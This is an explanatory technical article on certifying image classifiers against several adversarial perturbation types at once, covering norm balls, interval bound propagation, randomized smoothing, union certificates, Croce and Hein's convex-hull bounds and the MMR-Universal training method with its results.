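# Certified robustness against several perturbation types at once

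## What it means to certify several perturbation types

Neural networks classify ordinary images well, but an attacker can usually create an adversarial example by making a change too small for a person to notice that causes the network to return a wrong label. Work on certified robustness tries to prove that no change within a specified set alters the label of a given image. Most of these proofs deal with one kind of change, such as a slight shift of every pixel value. They don't rule out attacks of other kinds, such as rotations or large changes to a few pixels. Since 2019, a smaller body of work has tried to cover several kinds of change with a single classifier.

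### Threat models and norm balls

Every robustness proof needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may do. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) expresses it as a set S of allowed perturbations. An adversarial example for an input x has the form x + r, where r is in S (for rotations, the plus sign stands for a more complicated operation). The perturbation set consists of all the altered inputs the attacker can reach.

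The commonest perturbation set is an ℓp ball, which holds every input within a distance ε of the original in the ℓp norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to the pixels. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change. The choice of norm matters a good deal. Take a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of grey images with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, each valued between 0 and 1, and let the attacker spend a total change of 1 in two ways:

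| How the attacker spends a total change of 1 | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it on one pixel | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Evenly over all 784 pixels | 1 | 0.036 | 0.0013 |

In the ℓ1 norm the two changes are equally large. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.1 excludes the first but easily contains the second. It even lets the attacker shift every pixel by 0.1, a total change of 78.4. The ℓ2 norm lies in between. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 allows a change of 255 (on the usual scale from 0 to 255) in one pixel, 80 in each of ten pixels, 25 in each of a hundred or 8 in each of a thousand.

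Some attacks do not fit in a small ball of any of these kinds. Rotating a picture of a car by 10° can change nearly every pixel by a lot, though the picture still shows a car. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) therefore describes such a threat model by its parameters. The attacker chooses an angle or a brightness level from a stated range, and the perturbation set is the set of resulting images. These attacks need little skill. In the paper's experiments, changing brightness at random within ±40% reduced a strong classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 74.4% to 21.8%.

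### Proof against surviving attacks

A certificate is a proof that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the perturbation set. Some certificates are deterministic, and others hold with a stated high probability. An alternative that takes less computation is to attack the classifier and check whether its answer changes. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes the input step by step in the direction that raises the classifier's error, and moves the input back into the set whenever a step takes it outside.

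A network can survive a PGD attack and still be vulnerable to another perturbation within the same radius. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show a digit "eight" that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts, within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. Exhaustive search of the same ball found an image that the network labelled "two". Stronger attacks have also broken many defences that had seemed to work.

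Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate exists. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under the attacks tried. The true robust accuracy lies between them. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes corresponding bounds on training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. An attack gives a lower bound on the worst loss in the ball, and a certifier gives an upper bound. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) notes that proving even simple properties of a network is NP-complete, so the time needed for an exact answer can grow very rapidly with the network's size. Most certifiers therefore use conservative bounds and sometimes fail to certify an input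 that is in fact robust, so a low certified accuracy may reflect either a fragile network or loose bounds.

A certificate also does not make a system secure by itself, because it covers only the stated set of perturbations. *Position* (2025), a paper on whether certificates amount to security, argues that they are still far from being widely deployed for security.

### Interval bound propagation

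Much of the deterministic work on several perturbation types uses interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP starts with a box, which is an interval of possible values for each pixel, and computes a new box after each layer of the network. Each new box is guaranteed to contain every value the layer can produce from inputs in the previous box.

A typical layer computes z = Wx + b and then applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input box has centre μ and radius r, the box for z has centre Wμ + b and radius |W|r, where |W| is W with each entry replaced by its absolute value. Applying ReLU to both ends of each interval in that box gives the layer's output box.

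Suppose a layer has inputs x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, the attacker may change each by up to 0.1, and the layer outputs the difference x₁ − x₂ and the sum x₁ + x₂. Without an attack, the outputs are 0.1 and 0.9. Each can change by up to 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so they lie in [−0.1, 0.3] and [0.7, 1.1]. ReLU turns the first interval into [0, 0.3] and leaves the second unchanged. If these outputs are the scores of two classes, the second class's lowest possible score, 0.7, is above the first's highest, 0.3, which certifies that the second class wins for every perturbation the attacker can make.

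The example also shows where IBP loses precision. The intervals guarantee a lead of 0.4, but the smallest lead that any allowed input produces is 0.6, because no single input both raises the first score to 0.3 and lowers the second to 0.7. This looseness accumulates over many layers, and on a network trained in the ordinary way the final intervals can be too wide to prove anything. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by training the network on the bounds. This is practical because a pass of IBP takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, and the network adapts during training until the bounds become fairly tight. Training built on IBP remains the state of the art among deterministic methods according to both Kaulen and colleagues and Melis and colleagues, although the best current versions combine the IBP bound with adversarial examples.

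### Gaussian randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no access to the layers at all. Start with any classifier f and an input x, add independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, and let f label the noisy copy. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often over many such copies. Let p be the probability of that label, and suppose p is above one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same answer at every input within the ℓ2 radius

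R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse.

If the attacker moves x by δ, the whole cloud of noisy copies also moves by δ. Among all classifiers that give the winning label to a share p of the original cloud, the one whose share drops most after the move has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. Its share after the move is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ is smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p). For example, with σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, so the certified radius is about 0.64.

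Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so one estimates a lower bound on it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a chance of at most 0.1% that the stated radius was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Certified accuracy on ImageNet was 49% at radius 0.5 and 12% at radius 3.0. They used more noise for the larger radius, since more noise allows larger radii, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), smoothing is still one of the two leading approaches to ℓ2 certificates. The other uses Lipschitz networks, whose output can change only at a limited rate as the input changes.

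Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius cannot be improved if p is all one knows about f. The set on which g is provably constant is then exactly this ℓ2 ball. A perturbation bounded in another norm is therefore certified only if it also lies inside this ball, and certifying any others requires more information about f.

### Unions and compositions

With several perturbation types on the table, the threat model has to specify how the attacker may use them. In a union, the attacker picks one type for each input. For norm balls, Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, write the set of allowed perturbations as

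Δ = Δ₁ ∪ Δ₂ ∪ Δ∞,

where each Δₚ is a ball in its own norm with its own radius. A classifier's answer is constant on the whole union exactly when it equals the answer at x on every member, so a certificate for a union splits into separate checks. One can run an ℓ1 certifier, an ℓ2 certifier and an ℓ∞ certifier, each built on a different technique, and accept the input if all of them succeed. If the certificates are probabilistic, their chances of error add up at worst: two certificates that each fail with probability 0.1% give a union certificate that fails with probability at most 0.2%.

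The checks must concern the same classifier, which is easy to overlook with smoothing. Gaussian noise gives ℓ2 certificates, and researchers have used Laplace noise to obtain ℓ1 certificates. Smoothing one network in these two ways yields two different classifiers, which may disagree even on the unaltered image. So an ℓ2 certificate for one and an ℓ1 certificate for the other do not give a union certificate for either.

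In a composition, the attacker applies several types to the same input. Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, write the result as

Aₙ(… A₂(A₁(x; δ₁); δ₂) …; δₙ),

where each Aₖ is an operation such as a rotation or a change of hue and each δₖ comes from an interval of its own. The order of the operations can matter. If every operation has a setting that does nothing, the composition includes each single type as a special case, and a certificate for the composition therefore covers the union as well.

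A classifier can be certified against each perturbation type separately and still fail when an attacker combines them. For example, suppose a classifier answers "cat" as long as a score stays above zero, and an image has a score of 1. If dimming the image can lower the score by at most 0.7 and pixel noise can lower it by at most 0.6, each type has a valid certificate, but an attacker who uses both can bring the score down to −0.3.

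*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for smoothed classifiers that take an image and a text together. The method adds noise to the two parts independently, but the worst-case classifier for the pair has a single threshold on a sum to which both contribute, rather than a separate threshold for each. Perturbing the text therefore reduces the margin on which the image certificate depends. An attacker can stay within the radii certified separately for the image and the text and still violate the joint condition, so combining the certificates requires a proof about the joint perturbation set.

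### Union certified accuracy

The natural measure for a union is union certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate against every type. One cannot work it out from the separate certified accuracies, but they do confine it. Suppose a classifier has certificates against the first type on a share a of the inputs, and against the second on a share b. The inputs with both certificates belong to each of these groups, so their share is at most min(a, b). On the other side, a share 1 − a lacks the first certificate and a share 1 − b lacks the second. If these failures never coincide, they remove (1 − a) + (1 − b) of the inputs and leave a + b − 1, or nothing if that number is negative. Hence

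max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ union certified accuracy ≤ min(a, b).

If a classifier has certified accuracy a = 0.9 against one perturbation type and b = 0.7 against another, its certified accuracy against their union is between 0.6 and 0.7. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, it can be anywhere from zero to 0.4. For three types, the lower limit becomes a + b + c − 2.

In real networks, the union accuracy can be close to its upper limit. *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (Jiang, Cheung and Singh, 2024) reports certified accuracies for networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, at radii of 8/255 for ℓ∞, 0.5 for ℓ2 and 1.0 for ℓ1. A network trained for ℓ∞ certificates alone reached 36.3% for ℓ∞, 6.0% for ℓ2, 3.8% for ℓ1 and 3.5% for the union. Across all seven networks in this comparison, the union was never more than four percentage points below the weakest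 single figure. The weakest type largely determines the union because images that fail certification for another type mostly fail for the weakest type too.

For this reason, an average over types can mislead. The network that Jiang and colleagues trained for ℓ2 alone had certificates for 56.5% of the images in ℓ2, 75.8% in ℓ1 and none in ℓ∞. The average is 44%, but the union is zero. Tramèr and Boneh define both average and worst-case error, and consider the worst case more natural for security because a real attacker will choose the type that works. Increasing robustness to one type may reduce robustness to another, which could limit how far the separate figures can rise together.

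### Why two specialists do not make a generalist

Tramèr and Boneh warn that combining two classifiers, each robust to one perturbation type, may produce an ensemble that is robust to neither. Suppose classifier A is robust to ℓ∞ perturbations, classifier B is robust to ℓ1 perturbations, and the ensemble averages their scores. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget cannot change B's answer, but may be able to make A give a wrong answer with such high confidence that the average is wrong too. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget may be able to do the same through B. It would help to use only the classifier that is robust to the attack, but the defender does not know which type of attack has taken place, if any.

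Maini and colleagues describe two variants of an MNIST classifier called ABS (analysis by synthesis) that could tempt someone into this. Both resist changes to a small number of pixels, but only one resists ℓ2 attacks and only the other resists ℓ∞ attacks.

An ensemble can lack a valid certificate even when its members have them. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, studied ensembles that try their members in a fixed order and return the first answer that comes with a certificate. This rule is unsound, even when all the members' certificates are for the same norm and radius. Suppose the first member has no certificate at an input x, so the second, which has one, supplies the answer. At a nearby input x′, the first member may have a certificate for a different label, which the ensemble then returns. Both members' certificates are correct,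 but each applies only to that member. In the worst case that Mangal and colleagues report, their attack cut an ensemble's accuracy to 11%, although its supposed certified accuracy was 97%.

A weighted vote can preserve the guarantee. But for a simple majority vote to certify a union of perturbation types, for each type more than half of the members must have certificates for the correct label. Two specialists cannot meet this requirement, because only one of them is certified against each type.

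### When one ball contains the other

Sometimes a union is no harder than one of its members. If one ball contains the other, a certificate for the larger covers both. For two norms with p smaller than q, every perturbation r of an input with d pixel values satisfies

‖r‖_q ≤ ‖r‖_p ≤ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ‖r‖_q.

A change to a single pixel makes the left side an equality, and an equal change to all pixels does so on the right. It follows that the ℓp ball lies inside the ℓq ball when ε_p ≤ ε_q, and that the ℓq ball lies inside the ℓp ball when ε_p ≥ d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q. The problem is a real one only between these limits, as Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, state:

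ε_q < ε_p < d^(1/p − 1/q) · ε_q.

Jiang and colleagues chose radii of 8/255 ≈ 0.031 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, whose images have d = 3072 values. Neither ball contains the other, because 0.5 lies between 0.031 and √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. Changing one value by 0.5 stays within the ℓ2 ball but goes far outside the ℓ∞ ball. Shifting every value by 8/255 stays within the ℓ∞ ball but has an ℓ2 size of 1.74, which is outside the ℓ2 ball. If the ℓ2 radius were 2, the ℓ2 ball would contain the ℓ∞ ball, and an ℓ2 certificate would also cover the ℓ∞ perturbations.

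By the same inequalities, a certificate in one norm implies certificates in others. The ℓ2 smoothing radius of 0.64 worked out above also covers an ℓ1 ball of radius 0.64 and, on CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.64/55.4 ≈ 0.012, or about 3/255, so certifying the union of these three balls requires no new method.

Attacks do exploit the extra perturbations that a non-trivial union allows. Croce and Hein attacked normally trained networks within an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball, neither of which contained the other. None of the adversarial examples found in one ball lay in the other.

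## How certificates for the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls extend to every norm in between

Certifying the union of an ℓ1, an ℓ2 and an ℓ∞ ball takes three checks. But there is a norm for every number p between 1 and infinity,

‖r‖_p = (|r₁|^p + … + |r_d|^p)^(1/p),

and nobody can run a separate certifier for each. Croce and Hein showed that the two extremes are enough. If a classifier keeps its answer throughout an ℓ1 ball and an ℓ∞ ball around an input, it also keeps it in some ball of every norm in between. The size of that ball depends on what else one knows about the classifier. For an arbitrary classifier it is disappointingly small, and for one that is linear near the input it can be several times larger.

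### What the two certificates guarantee by themselves

Let B₁ be the ℓ1 ball of radius ε₁ and B∞ the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε∞. Suppose neither contains the other, which means that ε∞ < ε₁ < dε∞ for an input with d pixel values. If the classifier has certificates for both balls, any adversarial perturbation must lie outside both. The guaranteed ℓp radius is therefore the smallest ℓp norm of any perturbation outside their union.

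The norm inequalities already given provide a quick answer. A perturbation outside B∞ has an ℓp norm above ε∞, and one outside B₁ has an ℓp norm above ε₁d^((1−p)/p). Since an adversarial perturbation is outside both, the radius is at least

max(ε∞, ε₁d^((1−p)/p)).

Croce and Hein's radii for MNIST are ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1, with d = 784. For p = 2, the ℓ∞ certificate gives a radius of 0.1 and the ℓ1 certificate gives 1/28 ≈ 0.036. The naive ℓ2 radius is the larger of these, 0.1, so the ℓ1 certificate adds nothing to the ℓ2 ball that already fits inside the ℓ∞ ball.

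This bound is too pessimistic because no perturbation attains both of its halves: one requires a change to a single pixel, the other an equal change to all of them. Croce and Hein's Proposition 3.1 gives the exact minimum:

(ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

The proof constructs the perturbation with the smallest ℓp norm that lies outside the union of B₁ and B∞. To be outside B∞, it must change some pixel by at least ε∞. If that pixel changes by exactly ε∞, the other pixels must change by a total of at least ε₁ − ε∞ for the perturbation to be outside B₁ as well. For p above 1, the norm is smallest when they share this change equally. Changing the first pixel further would not help, because it already changes more than the others, so any further change there would add more to the norm. On MNIST, the smallest such perturbation changes one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by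 about 0.00115, and its ℓ2 norm is 0.105.

The exact radius is therefore barely larger than the naive one. It holds for any classifier, however the two certificates were obtained. No larger radius can be guaranteed without further information, because a classifier might change its prediction just beyond the smallest perturbation that lies outside both balls.

### What linearity adds

An affine classifier computes each class score as a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The inputs where one class outscores another therefore form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. A half-space is convex, so if it contains B₁ and B∞, it also contains their convex hull. An affine classifier certified on both balls is thus certified on the whole hull.

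Suppose an attacker raises one MNIST pixel by 0.19 and every other pixel by 0.009. The largest change is 0.19 and the changes add up to 7.2, so the perturbation is well outside both balls. But it is a weighted average of a perturbation in B₁ and one in B∞. The first, with weight one tenth, raises only the first pixel, by 1. The second, with weight nine tenths, raises the first pixel by 0.1 and all the others by 0.01. An affine score changes by the same weighted average of the changes that the two perturbations cause separately, so if neither can change the correct classification, their average cannot either.

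Theorem 3.1 gives the smallest ℓp norm outside the hull. Write α for the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞ and q for the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1. The minimum is

ε₁ / (ε₁/ε∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q).

When ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, α is zero and the formula becomes ε₁^(1/p) · ε∞^(1−1/p). For p = 2 this is the geometric mean √(ε₁ε∞), which is also a good approximation when the ratio is not a whole number. On MNIST it gives √0.1 ≈ 0.316, about three times the radius that the union guarantees.

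To prove the theorem, Croce and Hein look at the flat faces that bound the hull. Each face lies in a hyperplane, the set of perturbations r for which a weighted sum v₁r₁ + … + v_d r_d equals 1. The hyperplane must not cut into B₁, where the sum can reach ε₁ times the size of the largest weight, so no weight can exceed 1/ε₁ in size. It also must not cut into B∞, where the sum can reach ε∞ times the total of the weights' sizes, so that total is at most 1/ε∞. The ℓp distance from the origin to the hyperplane is 1/‖v‖_q, so the closest hyperplane is the one with the largest ‖v‖_q. Under these two limits, ‖v‖_q is largest when the total is concentrated on as few pixels as possible. Croce and Hein show that every face of the hull has weights of this kind.

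For MNIST the cap is 1 and the budget is 10, so ten pixels have weight 1 and the rest have weight 0. The nearest point on such a face changes each of those ten pixels by 0.1, so its ℓ2 distance is √(10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.316.

The same radii, ε₁ = 1 and ε∞ = 0.1 with d = 784, give these guarantees for other norms:

| Norm | Naive bound | Outside the union | Outside the convex hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1.5 | 0.108 | 0.157 | 0.464 |
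| p = 2 | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.316 |
| p = 3 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.215 |

The hull's radius, unlike the union's, does not depend on the number of pixels. Its nearest boundary point involves ten pixels whether the image has 784 or a million, so the formula contains no d. The smallest ℓ2 change that leaves the union uses every pixel. In a larger image, the same 0.9 of change is spread over more pixels, and the ℓ2 size falls towards 0.1. It is already 0.101 at the 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The hull's advantage therefore grows with dimension. For p = 2 it is greatest when ε₁/ε∞ is about √d, where the hull's radius exceeds the union's by a factor of 3.8 for MNIST and 5.3 for CIFAR-10.

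### Linear regions of a ReLU network

A ReLU network is piecewise affine. Each ReLU leaves its input unchanged if the neuron is "on", meaning that its weighted sum is positive, and outputs zero otherwise, so the whole network is a single affine function as long as the same hidden neurons stay on. The on/off pattern changes only where some neuron's weighted sum crosses zero, which happens on a hyperplane. The inputs that share the pattern of x therefore form a polytope, a region with flat faces, which researchers call a linear region.

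*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) derived a certificate for a single norm from this structure. If a neuron's sum at x is z and its weights in terms of the input pixels are V, the ℓp distance from x to the hyperplane where the neuron switches is |z|/‖V‖_q. An ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel at once, so the formula divides by the sum of the weights' absolute values. It divides by the largest absolute weight for ℓ1, where an attacker does best by changing only the most influential pixel. The distance to the hyperplane where the correct class ties with another is the correct class's lead in score divided by the same norm of the difference between the two classes' weights.

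Let d_B be the distance to the nearest face of the linear region and d_D the distance to the nearest tie. If d_D is no larger than d_B, the tie occurs inside the region, and d_D is the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example. If d_B is smaller, the affine formula stops being valid before any tie occurs, and d_B is a lower bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

Croce and Hein's Theorem 4.1 extends this to all norms. Compute the smaller of d_B and |d_D| once in the ℓ1 norm and call it ρ₁, then do the same in the ℓ∞ norm and call it ρ∞. For a correctly classified input, the distance to the nearest adversarial example in any ℓp norm with p between 1 and infinity is at least

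ρ₁ / (ρ₁/ρ∞ − α + α^q)^(1/q),

where α is now the fractional part of ρ₁/ρ∞. None of the hyperplanes cuts the ℓ1 ball of radius ρ₁ or the ℓ∞ ball of radius ρ∞. Each one therefore has both balls on the same side, and their hull along with them. The ℓp ball that fits inside the hull is out of reach of every hyperplane, so within it the network is a single affine function and the correct class stays ahead.

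In an example with two pixels, the nearest hyperplane belongs to a neuron with weights 3 and −1 and a pre-activation value of 0.6. Then ρ∞ = 0.6/4 = 0.15 and ρ₁ = 0.6/3 = 0.2. The ratio ρ₁/ρ∞ is 4/3 and α is 1/3, so for p = 2 the theorem gives 0.2/√(1 + 1/9) ≈ 0.190. This exactly matches the direct calculation, 0.6/√10, because with two pixels the largest absolute weight and the sum of absolute weights determine both weights up to order and sign. With more pixels, many sets of weights can share the same two distances, and the theorem gives the smallest ℓp distance among them.

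### The limit of one linear region

The guarantee applies only within the linear region that contains x. If another method certifies a network on a large ℓ1 ball and a large ℓ∞ ball, those balls may span many linear regions, each with a different affine function. The hull argument then fails, and the certified radius is the much smaller one for the union of the balls.

The linear regions of ordinary networks are very small. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) measured the distance from 10,000 sample points to the nearest region boundary in networks trained on MNIST. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons. For a network with 200 neurons, that is between about 0.002 and 0.0075, far below an ℓ2 radius of 0.3.

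GeoCert, the algorithm from *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis, 2019), can search beyond the first region. It starts from the polytope around x and repeatedly crosses the nearest unexplored face until the nearest remaining face is a decision boundary. It has a valid lower bound on the distance to the boundary at every stage and ends with the exact distance. But it works on one norm at a time, and the number of regions to explore can be enormous in the worst case.

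Results from attacks suggest that the hull radius is a fair guide beyond a single region, though they are not proof. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, conjectured that the theorem holds approximately for deep networks. They trained on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks only, choosing pairs of radii that gave nearly the same ℓ2 radius for the hull, about 0.62, but very different ones for the union, from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks' measured resistance to ℓ2 attacks was similar for all the pairs, as expected if it depends on the hull radius. In another of their experiments, a CIFAR-10 network fine-tuned on only the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks kept 68.1% accuracy under ℓ2 attacks, against 67.0% for one fine-tuned on the worst of the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks, and each epoch took about a third of the time.

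### MMR-Universal

For a proof, the linear regions themselves have to grow. Croce and colleagues had already designed a training penalty for this purpose, the maximum margin regularizer (MMR), which pushes the faces of the region and the decision boundaries away from each training point in one chosen norm. MMR-Universal, which Croce and Hein introduced, does so in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together. For a training point x and K classes, the penalty is

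(1/k_B) Σᵢ [λ₁ max(0, 1 − d₁ᴮ(i)/γ₁) + λ∞ max(0, 1 − d∞ᴮ(i)/γ∞)]
+ (1/(K−1)) Σᵢ [λ₁ max(0, 1 − d₁ᴰ(i)/γ₁) + λ∞ max(0, 1 − d∞ᴰ(i)/γ∞)].

The first line penalizes faces of the linear region that are too close to x. Here d₁ᴮ(i) is the ℓ1 distance from x to the i-th closest neuron hyperplane, and γ₁ is the target distance. A hyperplane at or beyond γ₁ adds nothing to the penalty, one at half that distance adds λ₁/2, and one that passes through x adds λ₁. The ℓ∞ term works the same way, with target γ∞ and weight λ∞. The sum runs over the k_B closest hyperplanes, and Croce and Hein reduced k_B from 20% of the hidden neurons at the start of training to 5% at the end. The certificate depends only on the closest hyperplane, but moving many at once enlarges the regions faster and also improves neighbouring regions.

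The second line covers the K − 1 hyperplanes on which the correct class ties with another. The distances to these hyperplanes are signed, so if x is on the wrong side of one, the distance is negative and the penalty rises above λ₁ or λ∞. This part therefore also pushes the network towards correct answers.

The penalty has terms only for ℓ1 and ℓ∞, because Theorem 4.1 turns larger distances in these two norms into guarantees for all the others, including ℓ2. Training minimises the sum of this penalty and the ordinary classification loss. The best values of γ₁ and γ∞ were usually one to two times the radii that Croce and Hein wanted to certify.

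### Results on four datasets

Croce and Hein trained small networks, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer of 100 neurons, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing pictures in the same format), German traffic signs and CIFAR-10. They chose the ℓ1 radius so that the hull would hold an ℓ2 ball slightly larger than the one they wanted to certify:

| Dataset | ε₁ | ε∞ | ε₂ to certify | ℓ2 radius of the hull |
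|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.316 |
| Traffic signs | 3 | 4/255 | 0.2 | 0.217 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 2/255 | 0.1 | 0.125 |

On CIFAR-10, the union of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.037, so certificates for those two balls would not have reached the target without the convex hull argument.

Croce and Hein computed the reported certificates with two existing verifiers, because Theorem 4.1 cannot certify beyond the edge of a linear region. The verifier by Wong and Kolter replaces each ReLU with a looser linear description and handles all three norms. The one by Tjeng and colleagues solves the problem exactly by mixed-integer programming, with a limit of 120 seconds per image, and was practical only for ℓ∞. Both work best when few neurons can switch within the ball, which is roughly the same as having the hyperplanes far away. The experiment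 therefore tests whether the penalty produces networks that are easy to verify for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, not how tight the all-norm formula is.

The main metric is an upper bound on the union robust error, computed on the first 1000 test images as 100% minus the union certified accuracy.

| Dataset | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, MMR-Universal | Union error found by attacks, MMR-Universal | Upper bound on union error, MMR-Universal | Lowest upper bound of any other method |
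|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.85% | 3.04% | 12.4% | 20.8% | 99.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 9.32% | 18.57% | 43.5% | 52.9% | 86.8% |
| Traffic signs | 6.77% | 15.98% | 51.6% | 52.4% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 23.29% | 46.96% | 63.8% | 64.6% | 98.0% |

The comparison included ordinary training, adversarial training for one norm and for all three, and several methods of certified training for ℓ2 or ℓ∞. On most datasets, nearly all of them had an upper bound at or close to 100%. One MNIST network trained for ℓ∞ had certificates for 95.6% of the images in that norm but for none in ℓ1 or ℓ2, and therefore none for the union. Yet every adversarial example that an ℓ2 attack found against an ordinarily trained MNIST network was inside the ℓ∞ ball. An ℓ∞ certificate rules out such perturbations, but this is evidently far from certifying the whole ℓ2 ball.

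The penalty had to include both norms. When Croce and Hein applied MMR to ℓ1 alone on MNIST and used adversarial training for ℓ∞, the network had certificates for 84.3% of the images in ℓ1 and none in ℓ∞. When they swapped the two norms, it had certificates for 69.8% in ℓ∞ and none in ℓ1 or ℓ2. These runs used only the Wong–Kolter verifier, so the ℓ∞ figures could be somewhat too low.

Compared with ordinary training, MMR-Universal doubled the clean error on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and more than tripled it on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the network misclassified almost half of the unaltered images. Part of this increase comes from certified training in general, since the single-norm certified methods in the comparison had clean errors of 35% to 41% on that dataset. The network also lost some robustness within each norm. On CIFAR-10, the best method specialised for ℓ∞ left 48.0% of the images misclassified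 or uncertified in that norm, compared with 63.8% for MMR-Universal.

Adversarial training on all three norms produced networks that resisted attacks better than MMR-Universal. Their union error under attack was 57.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 63.8% for MMR-Universal, and 4.9% on MNIST, compared with 12.4%. But the verifiers could not certify any image for the union on either of those networks. MMR-Universal is therefore the better choice for someone who needs a proof, though perhaps not for someone satisfied with resistance to known attacks. The case for it is stronger on traffic signs, where its proven worst-case error of 52.4% was lower than the error attacks caused in every other network except the one adversarially trained on all three norms.

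For MMR-Universal, the error found by attacks and the upper bound from certificates are nearly equal on traffic signs and CIFAR-10, so almost every uncertified image is vulnerable. On MNIST they differ by more than eight percentage points because of the ℓ1 ball. Attacks within it succeeded on 6.4% of the images, while 20.8% had no ℓ1 certificate. Croce and Hein had no practical exact verifier for ℓ1, and Jiang and colleagues still describe the tools for that norm as less mature than those for ℓ2 and ℓ∞.

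These figures show the state of the field in 2019 and 2020. A larger architecture brought no significant improvement and took more computation to verify, and Croce and Hein later wrote that the approach works only for small networks and relatively small radii. Jiang and colleagues describe CURE as the first deterministic training framework for certified robustness in several norms, but MMR-Universal came about five years earlier. The two methods' results are not directly comparable because they use different radii. *UniCR* (2022) instead uses randomized smoothing, in a framework that approximates certificates in any ℓp norm.

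### Norms with p below 1

The formula for ‖r‖_p can also be used with p between 0 and 1, but it is then no longer a norm. With p = 1/2, changing one pixel by 1 has size 1, while changing two pixels by 1 each has size (1 + 1)² = 4. This is more than the two separate sizes added together, which violates the triangle inequality. Under such a measure, the same total change has a larger size when it is spread over more pixels. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional l_p Threat Models*, describe it as a softer version of counting the altered pixels, in which an attacker can alter a few pixels completely and others slightly, and the slight changes count for less.

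An ℓ1 certificate covers these cases without further work. For p below 1, the ℓp size of a perturbation is never smaller than its ℓ1 size, so the ℓp ball of radius ε₁ lies inside the ℓ1 ball of the same radius. Because pixel values range from 0 to 1, no change exceeds 1, and it follows that the ℓp size is also at least the ℓ1 size raised to the power 1/p. An ℓ1 certificate of radius ρ therefore gives an ℓp certificate of radius

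max(ρ, ρ^(1/p)).

An ℓ1 radius of 4, for instance, becomes a radius of 16 for p = 1/2 and 64 for p = 1/3.

Levine and Feizi obtained larger radii by adapting their earlier ℓ1 method. That method cuts the range of each pixel value into bins of width Λ, with a random offset, and gives the network only the ends of the bin that contains the value. Two values that differ by δ end up in different bins with probability δ/Λ, or with certainty if δ is larger than Λ. If an attacker changes an image, the network's input therefore changes with probability at most the ℓ1 size of the change divided by Λ. The class scores, averaged over all offsets, change by at most this amount, so the lead of the top class determines a certified radius.

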